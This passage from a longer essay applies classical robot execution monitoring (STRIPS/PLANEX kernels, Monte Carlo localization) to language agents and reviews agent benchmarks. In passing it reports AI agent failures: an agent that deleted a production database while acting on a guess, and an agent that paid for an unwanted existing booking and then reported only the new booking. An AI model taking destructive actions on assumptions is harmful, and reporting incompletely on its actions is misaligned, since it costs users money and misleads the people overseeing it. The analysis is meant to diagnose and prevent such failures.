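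STRIPS needed three lists for each action: its preconditions, its deletions (the facts it makes false) and its additions (the facts it makes true). Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, give the example of pushing a box through a door:

| List | Facts |
|---|---|
| Preconditions | The robot and the box are in the first room, and the door connects it to the second |
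| Deletions | The previous locations of the robot and the box |
| Additions | The robot and the box are in the second room |

Without the deletions, the model would place the box in both rooms at once.

Suppose the robot is in room R1 and has to fetch BOX1 from R2. STRIPS looks for an action that adds the missing fact, "BOX1 is in R1", and finds the push action. The push requires the robot to be in R2. The robot isn't there yet, so STRIPS makes being in R2 a new goal and finds an action that takes the robot through door D1. The plan is to go through D1 into R2 and then push BOX1 back through D1.

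### Kernels and the execution rule

A kernel is the set of facts that must hold at a given point for the rest of the plan to work. Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, calculates the kernels backwards. For a plan of *n* actions, the last kernel, *K*ₙ₊₁, contains the facts that make the goal true. Each earlier kernel follows from the one after it:

*K*ᵢ = *P*ᵢ ∪ (*K*ᵢ₊₁ \ *A*ᵢ)

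Here *P*ᵢ is the set of preconditions of action *i*, and *A*ᵢ is the set of facts it adds. The sign ∪ combines two sets, and \ removes the second set from the first. Before an action, the robot needs the action's own preconditions, plus everything that later steps need and this action doesn't add. The formula leaves out deletions because STRIPS has already ensured that no action in the plan deletes a fact that a later action needs.

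The plan for fetching the box has three kernels:

| Kernel | Facts that must hold | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | BOX1 is in R1 | None, the task is done |
| 2 | The robot and BOX1 are in R2, and D1 connects R1 and R2 | Push BOX1 through D1 |
| 1 | The robot is in R1, BOX1 is in R2, and D1 connects them | Go through D1 |

After every action, PLANEX tests the last kernel first and works backwards. If the last kernel holds, PLANEX stops. Otherwise it runs the action for the highest-numbered kernel that holds. If no kernel holds, it calls STRIPS to make a new plan.

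PLANEX therefore doesn't need to keep track of its place in the plan. If the box slips off the push bar and the robot arrives in R1 without it, kernel 1 holds and the robot goes back. If someone else has already brought the box to R1, and the model includes this, kernel 3 holds and the robot does nothing. If the robot ends up in a third room, no kernel holds and STRIPS has to plan again.

According to Fikes, if a kernel's facts are true in the robot's environment and every remaining action has its listed effects, the rest of the plan will complete the task. Fritz (2005), in the survey *Execution Monitoring*, points out that a kernel is what planning researchers call the regression of the goal through the remaining actions. The same idea therefore applies to planning languages richer than STRIPS.

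PLANEX could have avoided kernels by making a new plan after every action, but Fikes and his co-authors considered this too slow. In their tests without stored plans, STRIPS took between 3 and 14 minutes to produce plans of four to seven actions. Testing kernels was also slow, because a theorem prover had to derive each fact from a model of about 160 statements. PLANEX saved time by storing the kernels in a triangle table. Each column stands for the initial state or an action that provides facts, and each row for an action that needs them or the goal. Each cell lists the facts that its column supplies to its row. Because the kernels overlap, PLANEX can often rule out several of them with a single test.

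The table also records why each action is in the plan. An action's column shows which later steps use its effects, and the executor can ignore any effect that no later step needs.

### The three-box scenario

Fikes illustrates the method with an "anticipated scenario", which describes how PLANEX should behave rather than reporting a measured trial. The robot has to push three boxes together. B1 and B2 are in room R1 with the robot, and B3 is next door in R2. The robot's model contains three errors: it has the wrong location for B1, which is already next to B2; it omits another box, B5; and it lists door D1 as open when the door is closed.

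STRIPS uses this faulty model to make a plan of six steps:

1. Go to B1.
2. Push B1 to B2.
3. Go through D1 into R2.
4. Go to B3.
5. Push B3 through D1 into R1.
6. Push B3 to B2.

PLANEX begins with kernel 7, which requires B1 to be next to B2. According to the model it isn't. Kernels 3 to 6 have the same requirement, so this one test rules out five of the seven kernels. Kernel 2 fails because the robot isn't next to B1. Kernel 1 holds, so the robot sets off for B1 and bumps into B5. The movement routine backs the robot away, takes a picture and adds B5 to the model.

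None of the facts in the kernels has changed, so PLANEX runs the same action again. This time the robot steers around B5, but it reaches the place where B1 should be and touches nothing. The routine takes another picture and corrects the location of B1.

B1 is now next to B2 in the model, so kernel 3 holds. PLANEX skips the push in step 2 because its effect already exists, and sends the robot to door D1. The robot discovers that the door is closed, and the routine corrects the model again. Kernels 1 to 5 fail because they require an open door for step 5, which pushes B3 through it. Kernel 6 fails because B3 is still in R2, and kernel 7 fails because B3 isn't next to B2. No kernel holds, so PLANEX calls STRIPS.

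STRIPS receives each kernel as a possible goal, since the robot can rejoin the old plan at any of them. It finds a five-step plan that reaches kernel 6 by a detour through a third room. The robot goes around to B3 and pushes it back the same way into R1. PLANEX then runs only the last step of the original plan.

The robot's second attempt to reach B1 makes sense because its world model has changed since the first, so it can plan a different route. A list of its actions would not show that change, and the retry would look like pointless repetition. To judge whether a retry is sensible, we therefore need to know what the agent has learned since the last attempt.

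Shakey carried out a similar recovery in reality. Nilsson reprints the plan for an experiment in which the researchers would put a box in front of a door that Shakey was about to use, and notes that they later ran and filmed the planned experiments. Fikes and colleagues describe the filmed robot finding a box in front of the door and going around through another room. PLANEX didn't need STRIPS for this, because the stored plan had variables in place of particular rooms and doors, and PLANEX could fill them in differently. The film is evidence that the method could work on a real robot, but a single demonstration can't show how often it failed.

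### The four parts of execution monitoring

Fritz divides execution monitoring into four tasks. The agent first detects a discrepancy between what it expected and what it observed. It then diagnoses the discrepancy by estimating the current state of the world and what might have happened. Next, it evaluates whether the remaining plan is still valid and, preferably, still the best one available. If not, it replans.

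Fritz adapted this scheme from Bjäreland, whose monitor detects, classifies and recovers from discrepancies. Fritz added the separate evaluation step. He argues that many discrepancies in real environments are unrelated to the task, so an agent that replanned after each one would waste a lot of effort. He also prefers the term "replanning" to "recovery" because an unexpected change can be helpful, as when Shakey finds B1 already next to B2.

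In the three-box scenario, the robot detects a discrepancy when it bumps into B5, and the movement routine takes a picture to diagnose it. PLANEX evaluates the plan by testing the kernels, and STRIPS replans. PLANEX checks only whether the model contains the facts that the remaining steps need, not whether observed results match expected ones, so irrelevant surprises don't interrupt it.

In these terms, the website-building agent failed at detection when git printed nothing, while the Gemini agent without `sudo` got past detection but failed at diagnosis.

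Diagnosis doesn't always have to be complete. Fritz notes that an agent has no reason to choose between two explanations if its plan works under both. For example, if an agent finds that a folder already exists, it may not matter whether an earlier command or another user created it, unless the next step deletes the folder.

Two planners of the 1980s, SIPE and IPEM, also recorded the reasons behind a plan. SIPE recorded how long each action's effects had to last, for example, until a later action had used them, and marked the plan's assumptions. IPEM linked each action to the preconditions it served. According to Fritz, PLANEX used this kind of information only to judge whether a plan still worked, while SIPE and IPEM also used it to repair the plan.

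*Recovering From Execution Errors in SIPE* (Wilkins, 1985) assumes that new information reaches the monitor as ready-made logical statements, and doesn't address the difficult problem of deriving them from sensor data. Language agents constantly face this problem. The Gemini agent, for example, turned the `sudo` error into a false statement about its environment. A monitor that received this statement would have reached the wrong conclusion even though its reasoning was valid.

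### Where the method breaks down

PLANEX tests kernels against the robot's model, which may be wrong. If someone closes a door and the robot doesn't observe it, the kernel still holds in the model and PLANEX continues. The SRI researchers relied partly on the robot's actions to expose such errors. According to Nilsson's collection, a wrong model usually leads to an inappropriate action, which often reveals the mistake. Inappropriate actions reveal all three errors in Fikes's scenario.

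This approach is reasonable if inappropriate actions do little harm. Shakey could bump into a box and back away, but the PocketOS agent's error became apparent only after it had deleted the database.

The model also influenced where Shakey looked. In the filmed experiments, the model listed the contents of every room but one as known, and the software used this to decide when to take certain pictures. Shakey could therefore miss an unexpected box in a "known" room until it ran into it. To limit errors in Shakey's recorded location, the software increased its estimate of the error after every movement and photographed a landmark, such as a doorjamb, when the estimate grew too large. A statement that a doorway was clear had no such estimate, so it didn't become less certain with time.

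PLANEX can also repeat an action forever if the action's description is wrong. If the additions include a fact that the action never produces, the same kernel still holds afterwards, so PLANEX selects the same action again. Fritz gives an example, based on a true story, of a football robot whose kicking device stops working when a fuse blows. The robot tries to kick, sees the ball still in front of it and makes a new plan. But its description of kicking hasn't changed, so it plans to kick again, even though it could push the ball into the goal. Replanning won't help until the robot changes its model of the action.

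Fikes and his co-authors recognized this problem and suggested that a robot could remove the unreliable effect from the action's description, restrict the action to conditions in which it works, or change the routine that carries it out. They offered no method for doing any of these. Shakey's lower-level routines did have a loop suppressor, which was designed to count how often a routine had tried each action and return control to the calling program after too many repetitions. The designers admitted that this count might be a very poor measure of progress. The suppressor would stop a robot with a broken kicker, but it could also stop one that needed several attempts to get past a row of obstacles.

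Another difficulty is that nobody can list every precondition of an action. Fritz credits the computer scientist John McCarthy with identifying this qualification problem in 1977. SRI's descriptions of going through a door illustrate it. The simple example by Fikes and colleagues requires the robot to be in the first room and the door to connect that room to the second. The version for their planning experiments also requires the door to be open and the robot to be next to it. A version in Nilsson's collection requires the doorway to be clear on both sides but doesn't mention whether the door is open. None of them mentions a charged battery or a working radio link.

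A kernel can contain only facts that somebody has put in an action's description or in the goal. If the description of creating a directory omits free disk space, no kernel will include it, and a monitor that relies on kernels won't check it. Adding preconditions helps with known problems, but each one takes time to test.

### Kernels for language agents

A language agent's plan is often a short list in ordinary prose, if it writes one at all. The agent that built the website could have written "find the repository, create `main`, write the pages, commit them". This gives the right order but leaves out what each later step depends on. The following kernels are an illustration of what the plan might have contained:

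| Kernel | Facts that must hold | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The finished site is committed on `main` | None |
| 4 | The shell is in the repository, `main` is the current branch, and the finished pages are there | Commit the pages |
| 3 | The shell is in the repository, and `main` is the current branch | Write the pages |
| 2 | The shell is in the repository | Create and switch to `main` |
| 1 | The repository exists where the agent will search | Find and enter it |

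Three kernels include the condition that the shell is in the repository, so it would have been an obvious one to check. With a prose plan, the agent had to work out at each step that everything still depended on the result of step 2.

Writing down the kernels wouldn't have been enough. If the harness had recorded the change of folder as successful because the command returned no error, kernel 2 would have held in the harness's model and the agent would have continued. Shakey's software distinguished between an action ending and succeeding. A forward roll could end because the robot had arrived or because it had hit something, so the calling routine had to check the model for the result it needed. A harness could likewise treat an exit code as showing only that a command has ended, and accept a postcondition only after observing it.

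Transcripts also keep statements that are no longer true. If an agent starts a server and later stops it, the message that the server is running stays in the context, and the model has to infer that the message is out of date. Shakey's software removed some outdated statements automatically. It linked a statement such as "the robot is next to the box" to the basic facts behind it, including the robot's location. When one of those facts changed, the software discarded the statement the next time a program looked it up.

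Some recent systems give language agents a similar structure. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) describes a program that turns a catalogue of tools into a planning model, with each tool's required inputs as preconditions and its outputs as effects. A language model translates the user's request into goals, and a classical planner finds the sequence of calls. With three language models on four benchmarks, this system beat a standard tool-calling agent in all 15 comparisons. The score fell by up to 16.8 points when a language model wrote the plan instead of the program working out the dependencies. The loss was smaller with GPT-5 mini, so stronger models may benefit less. Most of the gain came from tracking which call needs which output, and a full search added to it when actions deleted facts.

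*GenPlanX. Generation of Plans and Execution* (2025) pairs planned actions with Python functions that check whether the expected effects occurred, and the system replans if an action fails. Its monitor examines the results directly but doesn't translate them into the planner's description of the world. It can therefore report that an action failed without working out which other facts in that description are now false.

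Language models can also try to supply the missing conditions. In *RunAgent* (2026), a model reads the task and derives constraints that must hold for the plan to be carried out correctly. This requires no hand-written action descriptions, but the model, like a programmer, may overlook a condition. RunAgent also handles repeated failures in a risky way. After a set number of failed attempts at a step, it uses a language model's response instead so that the plan can run to the end. This could be harmless if the step was to summarize a document, but if it was to create a file, a later step might depend on a file that doesn't exist.

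A tool's inputs and outputs cover only some of its preconditions. The `move` command in the Gemini CLI incident takes a source and a destination, and the agent supplied both. A planner given only these inputs would have treated the call as ready to run, because they don't show that the destination folder must already exist. That requirement comes from how the command behaves, so a person or program would have had to add it before a kernel could include it.

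## A robot moved without its knowledge

Shakey's world model recorded most facts as simply true. Later robots used a probability distribution to represent uncertainty about their position, but a distribution can also assign high probability to the wrong place. In the kidnapped robot problem, someone moves a robot that has correctly estimated its position, without giving it any information about the move. *Robust Monte Carlo Localization for Mobile Robots* (Thrun, Fox and colleagues, 2000) describes this as harder than starting with no estimate of position, because the kidnapped robot may still assign high probability to its old location.

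The problem goes back to Engelson and McDermott's *Error correction in mobile robot map learning* (1992). They argued that efforts to keep errors out of a robot's map must reach a point of diminishing returns, and worked on detecting and correcting errors instead. Researchers mostly use kidnapping, or moving a robot without its knowledge, to test whether it can recover from a total loss of position, but it also happens in practice, such as when robot soccer referees pick up robots and move them.

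### Monte Carlo localization

A popular way for a robot to find its position on a map is Monte Carlo localization (MCL). The same four researchers introduced it in two papers, Dellaert, Fox and colleagues (1999), in *Monte Carlo Localization for Mobile Robots*, and Fox, Burgard and colleagues (1999), in *Monte Carlo Localization*. It is a particle filter, which represents a belief state by a large set of guesses called particles. Each particle is one possible position and heading, and the robot's belief is strongest where the particles are densest. After every movement and sensor reading, the filter goes through three steps:

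1. **Move.** It shifts each particle by the distance and turn that the robot's wheels report, plus a random error.
2. **Weight.** For each particle, it calculates how likely the latest sensor reading would be if the robot were there.
3. **Resample.** It draws a new set of particles from the old one. A particle's chance of selection is proportional to its weight, so good guesses multiply and bad ones disappear.

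The first step is the prediction in the Bayes update, and the other two are the correction.

Thrun, Burgard and Fox (2005), in *Probabilistic Robotics*, illustrate this with a robot in a corridor with three identical doors. At first the particles are everywhere. The robot senses a door, and the particles gather beside all three. It drives on and senses a door again. Most of the weight now falls near the second door, the place that best fits both readings and the distance between them. In a real 54-by-18-metre office, a robot with 100,000 particles still had four candidate positions after driving 28 metres and settled on one after about 55 metres.

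### Why the filter can't recover

Once the robot has found its position, nearly all the particles are close to that position. Suppose someone then carries the robot to another room. The first step shifts the particles only slightly, so none reaches the new room. The second step gives them all low weights because the readings don't fit the old position. But the third step uses only relative weights, so a set where every weight is 0.001 produces the same draw as one where every weight is 0.9. The particles therefore stay clustered, and the robot appears as certain as before.

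An exact Bayes filter could recover if it had kept even a tiny probability on the new room. Suppose that probability is one in a million, and that each reading is ten times as likely in the new room as in the old one. After six readings, the two rooms are equally likely. But a filter with 1,000 particles will almost certainly have none in the new room, so the readings can't raise that room's probability.

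In 1,000 simulated runs, Thrun and colleagues moved the robot to a random place at step 100, and the plain filter failed to recover.

### Putting discarded positions back

The remedy in *Probabilistic Robotics*, augmented MCL, is to add random particles when the robot's observations start to fit its belief badly. The filter already has a measure of fit, the average weight of its particles, *w*_avg. This average estimates how probable the latest reading was, given everything the robot believed beforehand. The filter tracks it with two running averages:

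*w*_slow ← *w*_slow + *α*_slow (*w*_avg − *w*_slow)

*w*_fast ← *w*_fast + *α*_fast (*w*_avg − *w*_fast)

The rate *α*_fast is much larger than *α*_slow, so the fast average follows recent readings while the slow one reflects the robot's longer record. In the third step, the filter replaces each particle with a random one with probability

max(0, 1 − *w*_fast / *w*_slow)

If the slow average is 0.10 and the fast one is 0.04, this gives 1 − 0.04/0.10, or 60%. Of 1,000 particles, the filter then places about 600 at random across the map and draws the rest in the usual way. If the robot has moved, the few random particles that land near its true position will get much higher weights and multiply. If it hasn't, the particles at the old position will soon outnumber the others again. When recent readings fit as well as usual or better, the filter adds no random particles.

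A single bad reading may be sensor noise, so the filter smooths the averages. The table shows an invented case in which *w*_avg suddenly drops from 0.10 to 0.02 and stays there, with *α*_fast at 0.3 and *α*_slow at 0.01. The figures don't include the effect of the new particles on the weights.

| Poor readings in a row | Fast average | Slow average | Random particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0% |
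| 1 | 0.076 | 0.099 | 23% |
| 4 | 0.039 | 0.097 | 60% |
| 8 | 0.025 | 0.094 | 74% |
| 300 | 0.020 | 0.024 | 16% |

As the last row shows, if the fit never improves, the filter eventually treats poor readings as normal and stops reacting to them. The rule detects a decline relative to the robot's own record, so it may miss a belief that was wrong from the start.

Thrun, Burgard and Fox demonstrate the method on a legged soccer robot that a referee had moved. The first marker the robot saw from its new position changed nothing, because the fast average was still high. After several more sightings, the filter added enough particles for the robot to work out where it was.

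Random particles are wasteful, since most of them land in places that don't fit the current reading either. Lenser and Veloso had already proposed drawing new particles from the sensor reading in *Sensor Resetting Localization for Poorly Modelled Mobile Robots* (2000). Mixture-MCL, the method that Thrun and colleagues favour, generates a small share of its particles this way and weights them by how well they fit the robot's earlier belief and movements. It recovered fastest in the simulated kidnappings. Thrun and colleagues also tested it on recordings from Minerva, a robot that gave tours of a Smithsonian museum, after inserting errors that made the robot lose its position about once every 100 metres. Mixture-MCL reduced the time Minerva spent lost by up to 70% compared with the plain filter, and by 32% compared with random particles.

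In one camera recording, Minerva's record of its own movement went wrong after about 630 seconds, a real error that the researchers couldn't explain. The plain filter never recovered, although the recording went on for most of an hour. Mixture-MCL recovered quickly, and adding random particles worked about as well in this single run.

Thrun and colleagues object that a filter with added random particles no longer approximates the correct probabilities. The later book justifies adding them as equivalent to assuming a small chance of kidnapping at every step. This is a fair defence of a small, constant share, but a share that jumps to 60% is still a rule of thumb.

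### Surprise without doubt

A kidnapped robot can detect its error by noticing that its predictions have become poor. Checking its uncertainty won't help, because its particles are as tightly clustered as before. To recover, it must also reconsider places it has already ruled out, because none of its current guesses is right.

The same thing can happen to an agent at a terminal. The website-building agent got no output when it tried to create a git branch, which was odd whether or not it was in a repository. Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent was 95% sure it was in the repository, and that silence had a 1% probability either way. Bayes' rule leaves the belief at 95%, because silence was equally likely in both cases. But such an improbable observation is a reason to suspect that the agent has missed a possibility, such as the command's output being hidden.

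If asked at this point, the agent would truthfully have reported 95% confidence, so a rule to halt at low confidence would not have stopped it. Many of the terminal agents that repaired the wrong problem after lock-in were in a similar position, since they never reconsidered their diagnosis.

### The Belief-State Engine

Chattopadhayay and Halder's Belief-State Engine gives a language model the kind of explicit belief that robots have. The module computes the Bayes update, and the model receives only the resulting probabilities, not the history. The September 2026 evaluation used GPT-4o, by then an old model, on two tasks.

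In the first, a tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. Listening deducts 1 point and correctly indicates the tiger's side 85% of the time. After the agent listens once, opening the door that seems safe has an expected value of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points, so the agent should listen again. If the second sound agrees with the first, the probability that the door is safe rises to about 97%, and the expected value of opening it rises to about +6.7 points.

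With the engine, GPT-4o listened an average of 1.45 more times after the first sound and chose the safe door in 38 of 40 games (95%). Two other versions, one that saw only the latest sound and one that kept a written summary of its belief, each opened a door immediately in every game and won 32 of 40 (80%). The engine's advantage may be smaller than this, because a separate run of 25 games with the same engine and settings produced 21 wins (84%).

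In the second task, the agent attacked a simulated network of six machines, each either vulnerable or secure, for 64 possible states. Scans were sometimes wrong. The average score was −2.8 with the engine, 7.9 with the written summary and −5.4 with only the latest scan, but the uncertainty was too large to rank them. The agent compromised slightly more machines with the engine, averaging 2.5, compared with 2.45 with the summary and 1.95 with only the latest scan.

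Neither task tested whether the engine can follow a changing world. Listening doesn't move the tiger, and the network task didn't yet include state changes. Removing the prediction step from the Bayes update therefore made little difference, but it would matter for tool-using agents, whose commands change the files and services they work on.

### Can reasoning over text replace Bayes' rule?

Chattopadhayay and Halder say of their design that "no amount of reasoning over raw text recovers what Bayesian conditioning gives automatically." Taken literally, this is false, because the engine computes its probabilities from the history and a model of the environment, and anyone who has both can compute the same probabilities. They acknowledge that the belief is a function of the history.

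In the tiger game the calculation is short. If *d* is the number of sounds from the left minus the number from the right, the probability that the tiger is on the left is

0.85ᵈ / (0.85ᵈ + 0.15ᵈ)

Four sounds from the left followed by two from the right give *d* = 2, or about 97%. A language model that has the transcript and knows how accurate the sounds are could work this out in its reasoning or with a few lines of code. It may fail, or the order and wording of the transcript may affect its answer, but these are failures of inference because the model has all the evidence it needs.

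If the harness has cut the history, the evidence may be gone. Suppose it keeps only the last two sounds, both from the right. The model would then reason correctly and calculate a 97% probability that the tiger is on the right, but an engine that had carried its probabilities forward from the start would still have the correct answer. This advantage of an explicit belief state supports the earlier experiments in which restoring a missing number restored accuracy.

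The experiments don't test the claim. The researchers planned to include a ReAct agent that would see the history, but left it out because of the cost. They also left out a version that reasons step by step. The written-summary agent opened a door on its first turn in every tiger game, so it never had to update its summary. The prompts printed in the paper for the two comparison agents don't mention that the sounds were 85% accurate, while the engine had this figure built in. GPT-4o may have learned it in training, since the tiger problem is well known. A fair test would give a model the full history and the same figures as the engine, and a current model would probably do well on a problem this small.

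The engine is still useful because it does the arithmetic reliably, gives the same answer however the history is worded, and lets a person inspect the belief at every step. But with the history hidden, the model never receives the odd observation that might reveal that the engine's list of states is incomplete.

The engine could flag such cases because it already computes the quantity that augmented MCL monitors, the total probability of the latest observation. It divides by this total to make its probabilities add up to 1, but currently flags an observation for human review only if the total is exactly zero. The silent git command in the example above had a total of 0.01, so the engine would not have flagged it. Comparing recent totals with their long-term average would also catch a run of unlikely observations.

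### Planning from facts or from assumptions

An agent that doesn't know the state of the world can plan only as far as its observations reach, or fill the gaps with assumptions and plan all the way to the goal. In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, Huang, Cao and colleagues call the first approach conservative and the second aggressive. They compared the two in October 2026 using three models, DeepSeek-Flash, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B.

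The main task has 100 problems, each with nine rooms. The agent knows which room it is in and which room holds a coin, but not how the rooms connect. A conservative agent moves to a room it can see and then plans again. An aggressive agent guesses the connections, writes a complete route and replans when the simulator rejects a move. In some runs, the aggressive agents also got ten statistics about the problems, for example that room 2 is directly east of room 1 in 86% of them. The table averages the three models' results when they wrote their plans directly.

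| Planning method | Problems solved | Failed attempts per problem | Model calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 100% | 0.04 | 4.4 |
| Aggressive, no statistics | 99% | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Aggressive, with statistics | 100% | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Aggressive at first, then conservative, with statistics | 100% | 1.1 | 2.9 |

Guessing saves little and fails often without statistics, but saves about 40% of the model calls with them. However, Huang and colleagues never gave the statistics to the conservative agents, so part of this saving may come from better information. The results were similar for DeepSeek-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B on 100 household tasks, where the models had only common sense to guide their guesses. Conservative planning needed between five and six calls per task, compared with just under four for guessing, but it reduced Qwen's failed attempts from 2.7 to 0.1.

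The simulator rejects an impossible move and leaves the agent where it was, so a failed attempt does almost no harm. The PocketOS agent also acted on a guess, but the hosting company's interface carried out the deletion at once. Huang and colleagues recommend conservative planning when failures are harmful or irreversible, which seems right, although they tested it only in simulations where failures did little harm.

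Conservative planning doesn't protect an agent from a false belief that it treats as fact. In another version of the experiment, the models described the problem in PDDL, a formal planning language, and a classical planner found the route. DeepSeek-Flash often skipped the prediction step and left its starting room in the description after it had moved, so it was wrong about its location, much like a kidnapped robot. This error caused about 96% of its failed attempts as a conservative agent.

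The aggressive agents also ended up in the wrong place without noticing. A plan might tell the agent to go east to room 3 when the room to the east was room 7. The simulator moved the agent east, and the rest of the plan continued from the wrong room. This happened in 809 of 3,953 planning rounds, and 805 of those later ended in a rejected move. Comparing the expected room with the actual one after each move would have exposed the mistake sooner.

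The models that wrote PDDL also treated the statistics almost as facts, relying most heavily on those with high percentages. When given statistics, Gemini-3-Flash failed by contradicting a known connection 0.79 times per problem, up from 0.47 without them. It sometimes put back a likely connection that it had already observed to be absent, although a correct Bayes update would have reduced the probability of that connection to zero. The statistics were perfectly accurate because they came from the test problems themselves. An agent with outdated statistics would presumably do worse.

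### Who lists the possible states?

Somebody has to give a robot's filter a map and a model of the robot's sensors. The tiger game has two states and the simulated network has 64, with error rates that the researchers chose. Chattopadhayay and Halder suggest that an operator could supply such a model where good records exist, as for a network with a documented inventory. If the probabilities are uncertain, the engine can treat them as additional unknowns or learn them from data. They acknowledge that none of their guarantees hold if the model is wrong.

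Thrun (2002) writes that all models in robotics lack important state variables that affect a robot's sensors and movements. His work with particle filters shows that an incomplete model can still be very useful, but describing a robot's position takes only three numbers, and the map covers every place it could be. For an agent working on an unfamiliar server, nobody can list every possible combination of files, permissions, processes and settings, or say how likely each is to produce a given error message.

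A language model could propose the possibilities itself. The Gemini agent that saw "sudo: not found" might have listed "I lack permission" and "`sudo` is not installed", and one more command would have distinguished them. Listing alternatives would help an agent that had considered only one explanation. But Bayes' rule only divides probability among the listed explanations, so if the true one is missing, the agent is in the same position as a robot with no particles in the right room.

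Adding "something else" to the list reserves some probability for explanations the agent hasn't thought of, but the agent then has to estimate how likely each observation would be under them. A harness could use a rough substitute, such as asking the agent for new explanations after several surprising results in a row. It can't generate them at random, as augmented MCL does, because it has no map of all possible server states to draw from.

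Mixture-MCL offers a more practical model because it starts from the latest sensor reading and then checks the result against earlier estimates. An agent could similarly print its current directory, list the files there and work out what would explain them, then compare the answer with its earlier beliefs. The website-building agent only needed to print its current directory, without estimating any probabilities.

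## Checking the environment before and after an action

Like the website-building agent, most agents have tools that could reveal their mistakes, but they often don't use them. *ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in simulated apps for shopping, messaging, booking flights and trading stocks, and recorded both what each agent got right and what it changed by mistake.

### Starting states that aren't empty

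The benchmark has 47 tasks and more than 300 tools, which agents call through the Model Context Protocol, a standard interface between models and tools. About half of the tools are self-contained utilities such as calculators. The others belong to seven apps that keep their state between calls, and many of these tools work only after the agent has used another one. To send a message, for example, an agent may have to speed up a slow network connection, look up the recipient's ID, unblock the contact and request extra privileges.

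Before each run, a program fills the apps with contacts, bookings and other data. It picks them at random using a numerical seed, and the same seed always produces the same starting state and tool failures. Li and colleagues can therefore compare the final state with the correct one item by item. An agent solves a task only if it makes every required change and no others. The misbehaviour rate in the table is the number of unwanted changes divided by the number of required ones.

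| | Tasks solved | Required changes made | Misbehaviour rate | Successful calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human volunteers | 93.6% | 97.7% | 0.8% | 10.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.3% | 85.8% | 4.4% | 10.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44.7% | 81.2% | 7.4% | 9.4 |
| GLM-4.7 | 42.6% | 72.1% | 10.9% | 9.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 41.8% | 75.5% | 7.4% | 9.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39.7% | 76.5% | 5.9% | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-Max | 31.2% | 64.1% | 6.3% | 8.5 |
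| GPT-5.1 | 19.1% | 24.6% | 1.4% | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.5% | 25.6% | 14.9% | 18.7 |

GPT-5.1 had a low misbehaviour rate because it often gave up after an error and so had few chances to change the wrong thing, not because it was careful. The three volunteers used the same tools and instructions as the models and made about as many calls as Gemini 3 Flash, so they apparently did better by choosing their calls well. All of these models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may do considerably better.

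Li and colleagues describe "clean-slate" bias as the most pervasive problem. Agents with this bias assume the environment starts out empty or in its default state. In their example, a shopping cart already contains a banana, and the checkout tool buys everything in the cart. An agent that adds the requested items and checks out without looking in the cart also buys the banana.

Gemini 3 Flash had to book the cheapest economy flight from Zurich to Warsaw as part of a longer task. The app already held an unpaid booking for $940, but the agent never listed the existing bookings. It added a $930 flight and called a tool that pays for every pending booking. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to a ticket in the wrong passenger's name, but the tool's description implies that the user also paid for the old booking. The agent's final message mentioned only the new booking.

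The same model did check the cart when it had to buy 10 kg of grapes. It added them, listed the cart's contents, found nothing else and then paid. It can evidently make this kind of check but doesn't do so consistently. The prompt explained how to call the tools but didn't advise agents to inspect the starting state. Adding a sentence advising this might have reduced the bias, but Li and colleagues didn't test it.

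### Faulty tools

A check helps only if the agent can interpret the result, which is harder when the tools are unreliable. *Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) injected one of five kinds of fault into each of 1,106 tasks that originally had working tools. Every task could still be solved, for example by retrying a call, switching to another tool or comparing sources. The accuracies below are averages over 12 models.

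| Injected fault | What goes wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Output drift | The tool returns the right value in an unexpected format | 58% |
| Specification drift | The tool no longer matches its documentation, such as after a change of units | 42% |
| Execution failure | The call times out or crashes | 33% |
| Cross-source conflict | Several sources give incomplete or inconsistent answers | 32% |
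| Invocation error | The tool receives missing or altered arguments | 26% |

The best model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved 51% of the tasks. On a sample of 200 tasks, five models scored roughly 35 to 50 percentage points lower with the faults than without them.

Average accuracy also fell as tasks needed more tools, from 42% with up to three tools to 39% with four and 34% with five or more. The *p*ⁿ model predicts a steeper decline, from 42% with three tools to about 24% with five. Each task contains only one kind of fault, so a longer chain of tools doesn't necessarily contain more faults.

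Making more calls did not clearly help. Tian and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.33 between accuracy and the number of calls a model made per tool in the task. With 12 models, that could easily be chance. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite averaged 0.77 calls per tool, while GPT-4o averaged 0.95 and solved only 36% of the tasks. After a failed call, agents most often tried the same tool again, which makes sense after a timeout but doesn't help if the documentation is out of date.

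A further experiment suggests that agents failed mainly because they could not work out what was wrong. Tian and colleagues found that giving failed agents ten more rounds raised accuracy by 3.5 to 11.5 points, while telling them what was wrong with the tools raised it by 25.5 to 35.5 points. However, a hint about the fault also reveals much of the remedy, and a real harness seldom has enough information to provide such a hint.

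### Planned sensing

Roboticists tried to make checks more useful by deciding in advance what each one should find. *Generating Perception Requests and Expectations to Verify the Execution of Plans* (Doyle, Atkinson and Doshi, 1986) describes a program that inserts "perception requests" into a robot's plan. Each request specifies something for the robot to sense and the value it should find if the plan is on track. The requests typically test an action's preconditions or postconditions. As the robot carries out the plan, it compares the actual values with the expected ones.

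A language agent could do the same by writing down what it expects before it runs a command. The website-building agent might have written that git would confirm the new branch. The empty output would then have contradicted a specific prediction, and a contradiction is harder to overlook than output that merely seems odd.

A robot can't check everything, so its program has to choose what to monitor. Fritz lists the four criteria that Doyle and colleagues proposed: how uncertain a fact is, whether later actions depend on it, how important it is, and how easily the robot could recover if it were false. He considers this choice still unresolved as of 2005. The kernels that Shakey's plan executor tested cover only the second criterion.

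In the flight task, all four criteria favor checking the list of pending bookings. The agent doesn't know what the user left there, the payment depends on it, an extra ticket is expensive, and the app refunds only 95% of a cancelled booking. With a planned check, the agent would list the bookings just before payment and confirm that exactly one is unpaid.

### Who makes the check

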